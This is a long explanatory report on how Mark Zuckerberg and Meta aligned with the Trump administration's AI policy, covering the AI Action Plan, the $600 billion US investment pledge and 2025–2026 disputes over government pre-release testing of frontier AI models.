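# Mark Zuckerberg's alignment with the Trump administration on AI policy

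## How did Zuckerberg come to back Trump's AI policy in 2025?

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds AI models, for several years under the name Llama. In 2024 Donald Trump, then campaigning for a second term as US president, threatened him with prison. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg sat next to Trump and pledged to invest at least $600 billion in the United States. By then, Meta's head of global affairs had publicly applauded the administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, which favours lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and AI models that anyone can download.

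Meta had wanted some of those things, especially downloadable models, well before Trump won the 2024 election, so the agreement on AI policy and the personal reconciliation have different histories.

### From threat to settlement

The quarrel began with the 2020 election. Zuckerberg and his wife gave about $400 million that year to non-profit groups that helped local election offices run the vote during the pandemic, and many Republicans believed the money had favoured Democratic areas. In January 2021, Facebook suspended Trump's account after his supporters stormed the Capitol, and Trump sued. In *Save America*, a book published in September 2024, Trump accused Zuckerberg of plotting against him and wrote that Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal in the coming election.

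Zuckerberg was already backing away from politics when the book came out. On 26 August 2024 he wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee. He said that Biden administration officials had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19 and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He added that he would not repeat the election donations, because he wanted to be neutral and to be seen as neutral.

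After Trump's victory, Zuckerberg dined with him at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, on 27 November, and in December Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. On 2 January 2025 Meta promoted Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush, to run its global affairs in place of Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister. Five days later Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. On 29 January Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension, most of it for his presidential library.

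That same day, Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's earnings call that 2025 would be a big year for "redefining our relationship with governments". He said the country now had an administration that "prioritizes American technology winning" and would defend American interests abroad. He was praising the administration's general attitude, since it had been ordered to write an AI plan but had not yet done so.

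### What Meta needed from Washington

Training and running large AI models takes electricity on the scale of a city. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said that Prometheus, a Meta site in Ohio, would draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and that Hyperion, in Louisiana, could grow to five. Sites of that size need new power plants or large grid connections, as well as environmental permits, some from federal agencies.

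Meta also needed to stay free to give its models away. Its Llama models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Meta calls them "open source", but the Open Source Initiative says Meta's licence restrictions disqualify them, as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out. Meta makes its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it loses little revenue by releasing them, and it avoids depending on a rival's system. But the strategy is unusually exposed to regulation. Nobody can recall weights after release, so a government worried about misuse, or about China, has to step in beforehand. The ENFORCE Act, a bill in Congress, would have authorised export controls on AI models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction. According to the Foundation for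 American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI*, Meta lobbied against the bill because the controls might block its future releases.

State laws were another factor. Without a federal AI law, each state can write its own, and a company with one product for the whole country has to comply with all of them. Congress can prevent this by passing a law that overrides state laws on the subject, which is called federal preemption.

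### Meta's requests and the AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the plan three days after taking office. The White House took public comments until 15 March 2025 and published 10,068 of them. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely, including Meta's. Their page-by-page quotations allow a comparison of what Meta asked for with what it got.

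Meta put open models first, calling open-source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership". It argued that export controls on open weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests" and help China, and it named DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable open model had startled the industry that January. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also endorses open models, on the grounds that they could become global standards and therefore "also have geostrategic value". It leaves the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". Its measures to support open models are modest: better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and meetings to encourage small businesses to adopt them. The plan covers export controls on chips and chipmaking machinery in detail but contains nothing specific on model weights, so it neither imposes the restriction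 Meta feared nor rules out a later one.

Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models, especially for national security work, because agencies can run them on their own machines and keep their data in-house. The White House accepted almost all of this reasoning, noting that many governments hold "sensitive data that they cannot send to closed model vendors". It proposed a purchasing system that would let agencies choose among several models and adapt them, but it did not tell agencies to prefer open ones. Within two months, on 22 September 2025, Meta announced an arrangement to make Llama available to every federal department, which PYMNTS's *Meta Offers Llama to Feds to Speed Government AI Adoption* linked to the plan's objectives.

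Meta got perhaps half of what it wanted on state laws. It had complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment" and called for preemption. The White House proposed weaker measures that did not require Congress. Agencies that hand out discretionary AI money would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its own work. But the White House also opposed interfering with states' rights "to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", and a state that could do without the money remained free to regulate AI.

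Meta clearly did not get what it wanted on copyright. Authors were suing the company for training its models on their books, and it had asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted or public data is fair use, the doctrine in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Trump's AI Action Plan does not address copyright, though he raised it in a speech the day the plan was published. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge noted his remarks, agreed with him that the right to read and learn extends to AI training, and regretted that the plan included no way to protect that right. Meta needed the order less by then, because a federal judge had ruled for it in one of the authors' cases in June, while warning that other plaintiffs with better evidence might win.

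Permits and power are the reverse case. Meta's need was obvious, yet energy is not among the four requests that PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* drew from its submission, though it is on the lists for Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. The White House offered a good deal here:

- new "categorical exclusions", which spare a class of projects from full environmental review, for data-centre work that normally has no significant effect on the environment;
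- wider use of FAST-41, a programme that coordinates federal permits for large projects;
- a possible nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, so that builders would not have to notify the government before starting construction;
- federal land for data centres and the power plants that supply them.

The plan recommended keeping existing power stations open and connecting new on-demand power sources to the grid as quickly as possible. This may well be the part of the plan worth the most money to Meta. But its effect is limited because state regulators and local utilities decide much of what gets built. Louisiana's public service commission, for example, approved the gas plants for Hyperion in August 2025.

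Meta had not requested one part of the package, the measures on political bias in AI. Ropes & Gray's *Winning the Race* (2025), a law firm's summary, records that Trump issued three executive orders along with the plan, one of them on "Preventing Woke AI" ("woke" is a pejorative for progressive views on race and gender). The plan likewise recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". TIME reported that Trump told the audience at the launch that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality". Meta had been asking for less regulation, but this policy lets officials judge a model's political slant before they buy it, and Meta was about to become a supplier. There is no sign that Meta protested. In August it settled a defamation suit by the conservative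 activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its chatbot had made about him, and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI.

This evidence suggests that Meta can claim little credit for the matches. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also asked for preemption, and IBM and Cloudflare also defended open models, as Carvão and colleagues show. Platformer remarked in March 2025 that officials had already made clear what they would support. The companies were asking for policies that officials already favored, so Meta would probably have got a similar document even if Zuckerberg had never gone to Mar-a-Lago.

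### Who praised what

The praise for the plan came from Kaplan, who called it "incredibly important" in remarks to Fox News on the day of its release. Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* also includes this endorsement. In *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta paid the news site Axios to carry, Kaplan described the plan as "quite impressive" and objected to a patchwork of state bills.

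Meta can fairly be said to have endorsed the AI Action Plan, but Zuckerberg himself appears never to have praised it by name in public. The closest he came was in September 2025, when he said on the technology podcast *Access* that the administration was "more forward-leaning" on infrastructure. This praise was narrower than Kaplan's, since it covered the part of the policy that Meta was spending on but not the orders on bias or the threats to states' funding.

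### State laws and Meta's political money

Three weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected a much stronger measure than the plan's funding threat. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill, and in June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the moratorium with compromise language but failed, according to Construction Dive. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with almost every Republican in favor of removal.

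Meta then began spending on state politics. In August 2025 it set up a super PAC in California, and in September a second one, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Meta put $20 million into the California committee. By February 2026, *The New York Times* reported, it was preparing to spend $65 million in all on state politicians friendly to the AI industry, starting in Texas and Illinois, through separate groups for Republicans and Democrats. That figure is a budget from early in the election year and may differ from what Meta had spent by the November vote. Even so, Meta would have had little reason to budget so much for state races if it had been confident that Washington would soon override the state laws.

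In December 2025, after a second attempt at a moratorium had failed, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also extended the funding threat to federal broadband grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law to preempt state AI laws. According to *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, a commentator's newsletter by Tree of Woe, the same recommendations included easier federal permits so that AI companies could build generators beside their data centres, and protection for households against higher electricity bills. Congress appears not to have passed a general preemption law by late 2026, so that request, which Meta shared with nearly the whole industry, remains the largest one outstanding.

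### How much of this was new

Zuckerberg held nearly the same position on open models before Trump returned to office. He published his main defence of them, the letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on 23 July 2024, while Biden was still president and exactly a year before the AI Action Plan. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced its commercial rivals. He also addressed the objection about China, writing that closing American models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". According to TIME, his reason was that China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing their models.

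People more worried about safety than about China objected to this argument. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that an attacker has to get lucky only once but a defender every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Zuckerberg's argument does not really answer that point. Secrecy does little against China if Chinese spies can steal the weights anyway, but it may still keep a dangerous model away from a small group with no spies.

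Meta had been making the wider case to the government for even longer. In comments to the Commerce Department in March 2024, Meta (2024) focused on development, citing the United Nations and governments across the Global South on what open-source AI could do for health, science and inequality. By November 2024, when Meta was opening Llama to US national security agencies, its focus had shifted to American leadership. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) argued that an open model would become the world's standard whether or not the United States took part, and that it should be an American one. The March 2025 submission went further, referring to "American AI dominance" and China's "authoritarian values". Meta made the same request in all three documents but changed its reasons to suit whoever was in office.

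The Biden administration had already left Meta free to release open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its export rule covering advanced models, issued in Biden's last days in office, exempted models whose weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The Trump administration spoke more warmly of open models and took a friendlier attitude, but Meta's legal freedom to release them stayed much the same. Trump's policy differed more from Biden's on permits and on the states.

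Zuckerberg's commitment to openness was meanwhile weakening. On 30 July 2025, a week after the White House had endorsed open models, he published a short essay on "personal superintelligence", by which he meant AI that surpasses people and works for each user's own goals. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its next flagship model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in 2026. In July 2026, while Washington debated restrictions on Chinese AI, a Meta executive publicly argued for greater openness. The Next Web (2026) noted the tension with Meta's closed release, and also that Meta had sided with Microsoft, Nvidia and Elon Musk in support of open weights, against OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls on the most capable systems. Meta reportedly also signed Nvidia's industry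 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

In August 2026 Meta returned to open releases with its Glimmer series. Meta trained these smaller models on the outputs of Muse Spark, which stayed proprietary, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that American developers were at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals in several respects, including training data, and that policy should reduce the barriers. That sounds a lot like the copyright request that the White House had left out of its plan thirteen months before.

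## What did the $600 billion pledge promise, and does Meta's spending match it?

Zuckerberg made the pledge in one sentence at a dinner, answering a question from Trump. Under most definitions, Meta will probably reach $600 billion by the end of 2028. But neither he nor the company has said exactly which spending counts, and the amount Meta still has to spend varies by more than half depending on the definition.

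### The exchange at the dinner

Trump hosted technology executives for dinner at the White House on 4 September 2025. *Pool Reports of September 4, 2025* (Goodin, 2025), written on behalf of the whole press corps, describes one long table with 33 seats and a microphone at every place. Trump opened by telling his guests that he was making it "very easy" for them to get electricity and permits, then invited them to speak. Zuckerberg went first and said that all the companies present were making huge investments in data centres and other infrastructure.

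In footage of the dinner, Trump asks Zuckerberg how much Meta will spend over the next few years. Zuckerberg hesitates, then says it will probably be something like "at least $600 billion" through 2028 in the United States. The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025), a collection of tributes from the guests, made his estimate read like an announcement by replacing the hesitation with the bracketed words "Meta is investing".

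Later in the evening, an open microphone caught Zuckerberg telling Trump, "Sorry, I wasn't ready. I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Many people took the remark, quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025), as a sign that he had picked the figure to please the president. But Zuckerberg reportedly said on Threads, Meta's social network, that he had given Trump two numbers beforehand, one through 2028 and a higher one through the end of the decade, and did not know which one Trump was asking about.

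That explanation fits the words fairly well, since "what number" suggests a choice between numbers, but it is hard to check because Meta does not appear to have published the higher figure. Even on his own account, Zuckerberg was willing to let Trump choose which of Meta's plans to publicise.

### What the figure covers

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, soon clarified that $600 billion was "the total envelope" of the company's US investment plans through 2028. Smith reported that Li's figure included business operations as well as data centres and infrastructure. The pledge is therefore much broader than capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Operations include wages and electricity, and Meta would have to pay many of those bills even if it built no more data centres.

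In November 2025 Meta put the pledge in writing, in a post about the economic benefits of its data centres. It promised "over $600 billion" by 2028 for AI technology, infrastructure and "workforce expansion". Including the workforce is consistent with Li's broad definition. "By 2028" is less precise than "through 2028" and could mean a deadline a year earlier, though nothing suggests Meta intended to bring it forward. Some news reports called it a three-year plan, which would make 2026 the first year, but Meta does not appear to have named a starting year.

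### How much Meta still has to spend

The $600 billion pledge averages $150 billion a year if counted from the beginning of 2025, or $200 billion a year if counted from 2026. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was only $72 billion, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026).

Meta's capital spending has risen quickly since then. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. It spent $19.84 billion in the first quarter, well below that pace, as Meta (2026) reported in April. Spending rose to $31.1 billion in the second quarter, Li told investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). It reached $34.9 billion in the third, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, and Meta raised its forecast for the year to between $135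 billion and $145 billion. Spending for the three quarters totals about $86 billion, so Meta has to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth to reach the low end of its new forecast.

If the pledge counts 2025 spending and Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, the midpoint of its forecast, the total for the two years will be $212 billion. That leaves $388 billion for 2027 and 2028, or an average of $194 billion a year, and capital expenditure would have to grow by about 25 per cent in each of those years. If the count starts in 2026, Meta would have $460 billion left to spend in 2027 and 2028, which would require growth of about 38 per cent a year. Both rates are far below the increase of more than 90 per cent that Meta expects for 2026.

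In July 2026, Li declined to forecast capital expenditure for 2027, saying that planning was still "highly dynamic". Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quoted, expected technology companies' spending on infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate, it would reach about $213 billion in 2027. Meta could then cut back in 2028 and still reach $600 billion, counting from 2025.

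These calculations use Meta's worldwide capital expenditure because its quarterly results do not report US spending separately. Meta also has data centres in Europe and Asia. If a tenth of the money in 2025 and 2026 went abroad, Meta would have to spend about $205 billion in the US in each of the pledge's last two years, rather than $194 billion.

Operating costs have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. In July Meta expected total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for 2026, before it booked a $10 billion settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety. Most of these expenses probably arise in the United States, but only some can reasonably count towards the pledge. They include depreciation, which spreads the cost of earlier purchases over several years, so adding all expenses to capital expenditure would count the same servers twice. They also include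 foreign salaries and legal penalties. The table therefore uses an illustrative figure of $50 billion a year for qualifying US operating costs.

| What counts towards $600 billion | Capital expenditure needed each year in 2027 and 2028, counting from 2025 | The same, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure only | $194 billion | $230 billion |
| Capital expenditure plus $50 billion a year of US operating costs | $94 billion | $155 billion |

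Meta could cut its capital expenditure by a third after 2026 and still keep the pledge on the most generous reading in the table, but on the strictest it would have to spend nearly two-thirds more a year than in 2026. Li's description supports including operating costs, so the lower row is probably closer to what Meta meant, although the $50 billion figure could be very inaccurate.

### Leases, partners and outside money

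Capital expenditure figures also exclude a growing share of the construction Meta has initiated. The best-known example is Hyperion, its Louisiana data centre. In October 2025 Meta placed it in a joint venture owned 80 per cent by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20 per cent by Meta. The venture owns the buildings and Meta rents them, initially for four years, with options to extend. Meta has also guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves. Blue Owl committed $7 billion, according to *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026), and Dina cited a Nikkei study that attached $27 billion of debt to the site.

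Most of that construction money is not part of Meta's capital expenditure. Meta will record its rent as an operating cost and the servers it buys for the site as capital expenditure. A count of spending toward the pledge could fairly include either the full cost of the buildings, since they exist because Meta wants them, or only Meta's own stake and its rent. Adding the rent to the full construction cost would count the same money twice, because the rent repays the investors.

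Hyperion's $27 billion is less than 5 per cent of the pledge, but the choice matters more because Meta has done this more than once. In July 2026 it announced a similar venture with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, for a one-gigawatt site in El Paso, Texas. Meta also had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's accounts published by the SEC, the US securities regulator. By the end of June the total was $278.99 billion. BTW Media explained that a signed lease of this kind stays off the balance sheet until the building is ready for Meta to use.

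*Meta loses $124bn in value as AI spending plans hit US tech* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Meta's commitments of all kinds had reached about $825 billion by October. That is well over $600 billion, but it does not prove that Meta has met its pledge. *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, breaks the total into $355.7 billion in leases that have not begun, $454.5 billion in purchase contracts that Meta generally cannot cancel, and up to $14.7 billion for cloud services. Some of the leases do not start until 2036, and some of the purchases are for making headsets and smart glasses, so Meta will spend much of the money after 2028 and some of it abroad.

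The payment dates are more useful for judging the pledge. Meta is due to pay about $121.4 billion under these contracts in 2027, up from the $81.7 billion that was due for that year as of three months earlier. It has therefore committed to a large part of the spending it needs that year, even if not all of the money will be spent in the United States.

Paying for the rest is getting harder. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later, Gerut reported. In October 2026 Meta warned shareholders that its plans would require hundreds of billions in new funding in the years ahead. Its shares fell 7 per cent in a day. Four days later it announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock, starting with transactions worth $35 billion. Meta's ability to keep up the growth the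 pledge requires now depends partly on investors' willingness to fund it.

### Old plans, new tax breaks and no contract

No published agreement obliges Meta to spend the $600 billion. The pledge has no public timetable or penalty, and no agency appears to be responsible for checking it. The purchase contracts bind Meta only to its suppliers. Li told investors in July 2026 that Meta was building data centres and networks that would let it decide later how many servers to buy for 2028 and beyond. That is sensible planning, but it means Meta has not settled a large part of its spending for 2028, the pledge's final year.

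Much of the money was in Meta's plans before the dinner. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in computing power. Later that month, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion for 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before, and told investors to expect a similar increase in 2026. If spending had kept rising by $30 billion a year, it would have totaled roughly $460 billion from 2025 to 2028. Adding $50 billion a year of US operating costs brings the total to about $660 billion. The pledge could therefore have described existing plans and included no new projects. Meta's spending has since exceeded those plans, but its rivals' spending has also exceeded theirs, which makes competition a likelier cause of the increase than anything Zuckerberg said to Trump.

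Tax law gave Meta a further reason to spend. The budget act that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 restored the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year a company starts using it. Under the earlier rules, Meta could have deducted about 36 per cent of the cost of servers installed in 2026 that year, and the rest over the following years. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, the change postpones roughly $13 billion of tax for every $100 billion of servers. This frees up substantial cash, but Meta gives up the later deductions, so the change works more like an interest-free loan than a gift. It also helps much less with buildings, which companies generally still have to write off over decades.

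Meta (2026) listed an income tax provision of $18.95 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or 87 per cent of its profit before tax. Most of that was a one-off accounting charge of $15.93 billion, which Meta took because it no longer expected to use some of its future tax benefits under the new law. The charge did not take that amount of cash away from construction. It is unclear how much less Meta would have built without the tax change.

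### Zuckerberg's case for risking too much

On the *Access* podcast two weeks after the dinner, Zuckerberg defended the scale of Meta's spending. He said "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be poorly positioned in what he considered the most important technology in history. A couple of hundred billion dollars is about a third of the pledge.

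The argument holds only if superintelligence could come soon, being late would be hard to recover from, and surplus capacity would keep much of its value. Zuckerberg addressed the last point in October 2025, when he told investors that in the worst case Meta would slow construction until it had grown into what it had built. That is plausible for land, power connections and buildings, but much less convincing for chips, which lose value within a few years as better ones appear.

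A year later, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had committed "$100B or $200B" before anyone could tell him the bet would work, Dina reported. When he asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure, Wang said it was not clear at all.

Meta's investment has so far gone better than that exchange might suggest. Its revenue rose 26 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and its newest model, Muse Wonder Full, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several popular benchmarks, according to Deutscher. In July Zuckerberg said that other companies were offering to rent Meta's computing power "at a significant premium" over what it had paid. If those offers continue, Meta can recover much of its money even where its own products disappoint.

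But those offers depend on the same boom that led Meta to build. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2026 of "wrong-way risk" in AI deals, meaning that the investments would go bad just when the promised revenue failed to arrive. If demand for AI fell, Meta and its potential tenants would have spare capacity at the same time. Other shareholders would bear most of the loss, and they could not overrule Zuckerberg, who controls about 61 per cent of the votes while owning about 13 per cent of the company.

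## Did Zuckerberg's access to Trump change federal plans for testing AI models?

In March 2026 Trump appointed Zuckerberg to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of executives and scientists that can only make recommendations to the White House. His reported attempts to shape federal plans for testing AI models came in private conversations outside the council. He spoke with Trump by phone in May and August 2026, and with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner in September.

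Zuckerberg probably made little difference to the executive order that Trump postponed in May, and his August call did not end the proposal for an AI regulator. The September talk had a clearer result, reportedly leading to a voluntary safety accord that Zuckerberg drafted and Trump signed.

### The order Trump postponed in May

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was unusually good at finding security holes in software. In response, officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Their draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, so that agencies and selected companies could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

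The draft order was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that participation was voluntary and that one clause expressly ruled out using the order to create a licensing system. Several developers had already agreed to testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the order would mostly have added coordination and brought in the intelligence agencies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

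The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony planned for the afternoon of 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The best-documented objection came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. Politico and other outlets reported that Sacks phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. He worried that a later government could make the voluntary review mandatory.

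Zuckerberg's part is much less certain. Citing anonymous sources, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump spoke with each of Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but did not report what Zuckerberg said. *The Washington Post* reported that last-minute calls from the three men had persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk called that false. According to Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Meta also disputed it, saying that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the president dropped the order.

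Meta's denial and the Axios timeline may both be right. Trump could have decided early on Thursday, after hearing from Sacks, and spoken to Zuckerberg later that morning. The *Post*'s version cannot be reconciled with Meta's this way. Some later articles left out the dispute. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, for example, Lennett (2026) described an "overnight pressure campaign" that included Zuckerberg, but offered no new evidence for it.

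Even if Zuckerberg did call in time, the order might well have failed without him. One of the Axios sources said the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation, and Sacks had already made the argument about China. Technology companies had separately lobbied to cut the 90 days to 14. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had written to the president that week asking for mandatory tests.

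### The order he signed in June

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

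Those 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. The government could therefore have access for longer than a month before a public launch. Many news reports wrongly described the window as running up to public release.

The lobbying firm BGR (2026) identified two notable differences between the order and its May draft. The order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Both versions barred reading the order as a licensing system. The draft was already voluntary, although The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* later described the change as a mandatory review becoming a voluntary one. Those who lobbied against the draft won a shorter access period, but no published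 account credits Zuckerberg with that change.

The order satisfied few people with strong views. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it would give officials more ways to control AI developers. Both concerns are hard to assess because the details are secret. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary process. Forlini (2026) reported that three days after the deadline, companies were in Washington reviewing a draft, which the White House had no plans to publish. Outsiders cannot easily tell how thorough the tests are or which companies have agreed to them.

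### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in a July 2026 essay and briefed White House officials on it over the summer. He wanted a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA and have representatives on its board. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel violators. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA. The AI body would examine advanced models for dangerous abilities before their developers released them widely.

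The comparison with FINRA is weakest on product approval. As Politico observed, FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, but approving new AI products, or at least checking them, would be the AI body's main job. The Food and Drug Administration's role is closer to that. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the FDA's in May, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him for it on social media. An industry-funded body was easier for an administration that disliked regulation to accept.

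Sacks wanted a lighter alternative modeled on the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, which runs a voluntary system of age ratings. On his podcast in August, he argued that the association's standards had headed off more intrusive government action, and he said Musk supported the idea. He called the FINRA-style regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving tests. The administration was therefore choosing between two industry-run bodies, and only the FINRA-style regulator would test models before release.

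Zuckerberg and Trump discussed the proposed regulator by phone in the week of 17 August, Sophia Cai and Charles Rollet reported in Politico. The Next Web repeated their account without confirming it. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the proposal. Another person familiar with the call said that Trump had phoned Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to change his position and only wanted the regulator's appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. Both sources were anonymous, and Meta declined to comment.

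The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) attributed the story to Business Insider. That is probably not a second confirmation, since Business Insider and Politico have the same owner and the details match. The two sources can be partly reconciled, because Zuckerberg could have argued against the regulator and then asked for sympathetic people to run it in case Trump went ahead. That request would matter a lot, because an agency's leaders can make its tests stricter or looser without changing its rules.

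The call had no visible effect on the plan, which was still under consideration in early September. Sacks and Musk were pushing Trump in the same direction as Zuckerberg, and most of the large AI companies avoided taking a public position, though Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had posted favourably about the idea in July. The FINRA-style body does not appear to have been created by early December 2026, but much else happened that autumn, and nothing published attributes the outcome to the August call.

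The call does show that some companies can reach Trump more easily than others. Officials spend several weeks developing a proposal and consulting the whole industry, and then a few executives discuss it privately with the president. Politico reported that these conversations could slow or redirect policy and sometimes frustrated senior officials. After the May episode, Frazier and Rozenshtein had complained that policy made this way depends on who spoke to Trump last, and argued that stable rules would have to come from Congress.

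### Zuckerberg's case against delay, and the reply

Zuckerberg also made his case publicly in a July article for *The Wall Street Journal*, an interview with the *Financial Times* and an August essay. He argued that delays help China. In the August essay, he wrote that a policy delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership". He also argued that having rival companies review one another's models invites regulatory capture, in which regulated firms gain control of their regulator and use it for their own ends.

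The risk of capture is a good argument against the FINRA model. If Google and OpenAI had seats on the board of a body that could delay Meta's next model, they would have a reason to find problems with it. But a regulator can limit this by keeping competitors out of individual decisions or, as the June order does, by using government testers. And if Zuckerberg did ask Trump for light-touch appointees, he was himself seeking influence over the regulator.

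The argument about China depends on how much a month's delay would matter, which The Next Web noted no public analysis had quantified. A month of testing need not delay a launch by a month. A developer could hand over a nearly finished model while completing its own safety checks, and the government's review would then hold up the launch only if reviewers found a problem. But tests could take longer if agencies lacked staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, which would be a heavy load for a small testing office with a 90-day window.

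Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour testing, granted that companies that take part may ship later than those that do not, and that officials could use their say over "trusted partners" to favour some firms. They thought the security gain outweighed these drawbacks. Without a settled process, they argued, the government would still get access to models through private arrangements, and after a serious cyberattack it would hurriedly impose the kind of heavy regulation that developers had opposed a mild order to avoid.

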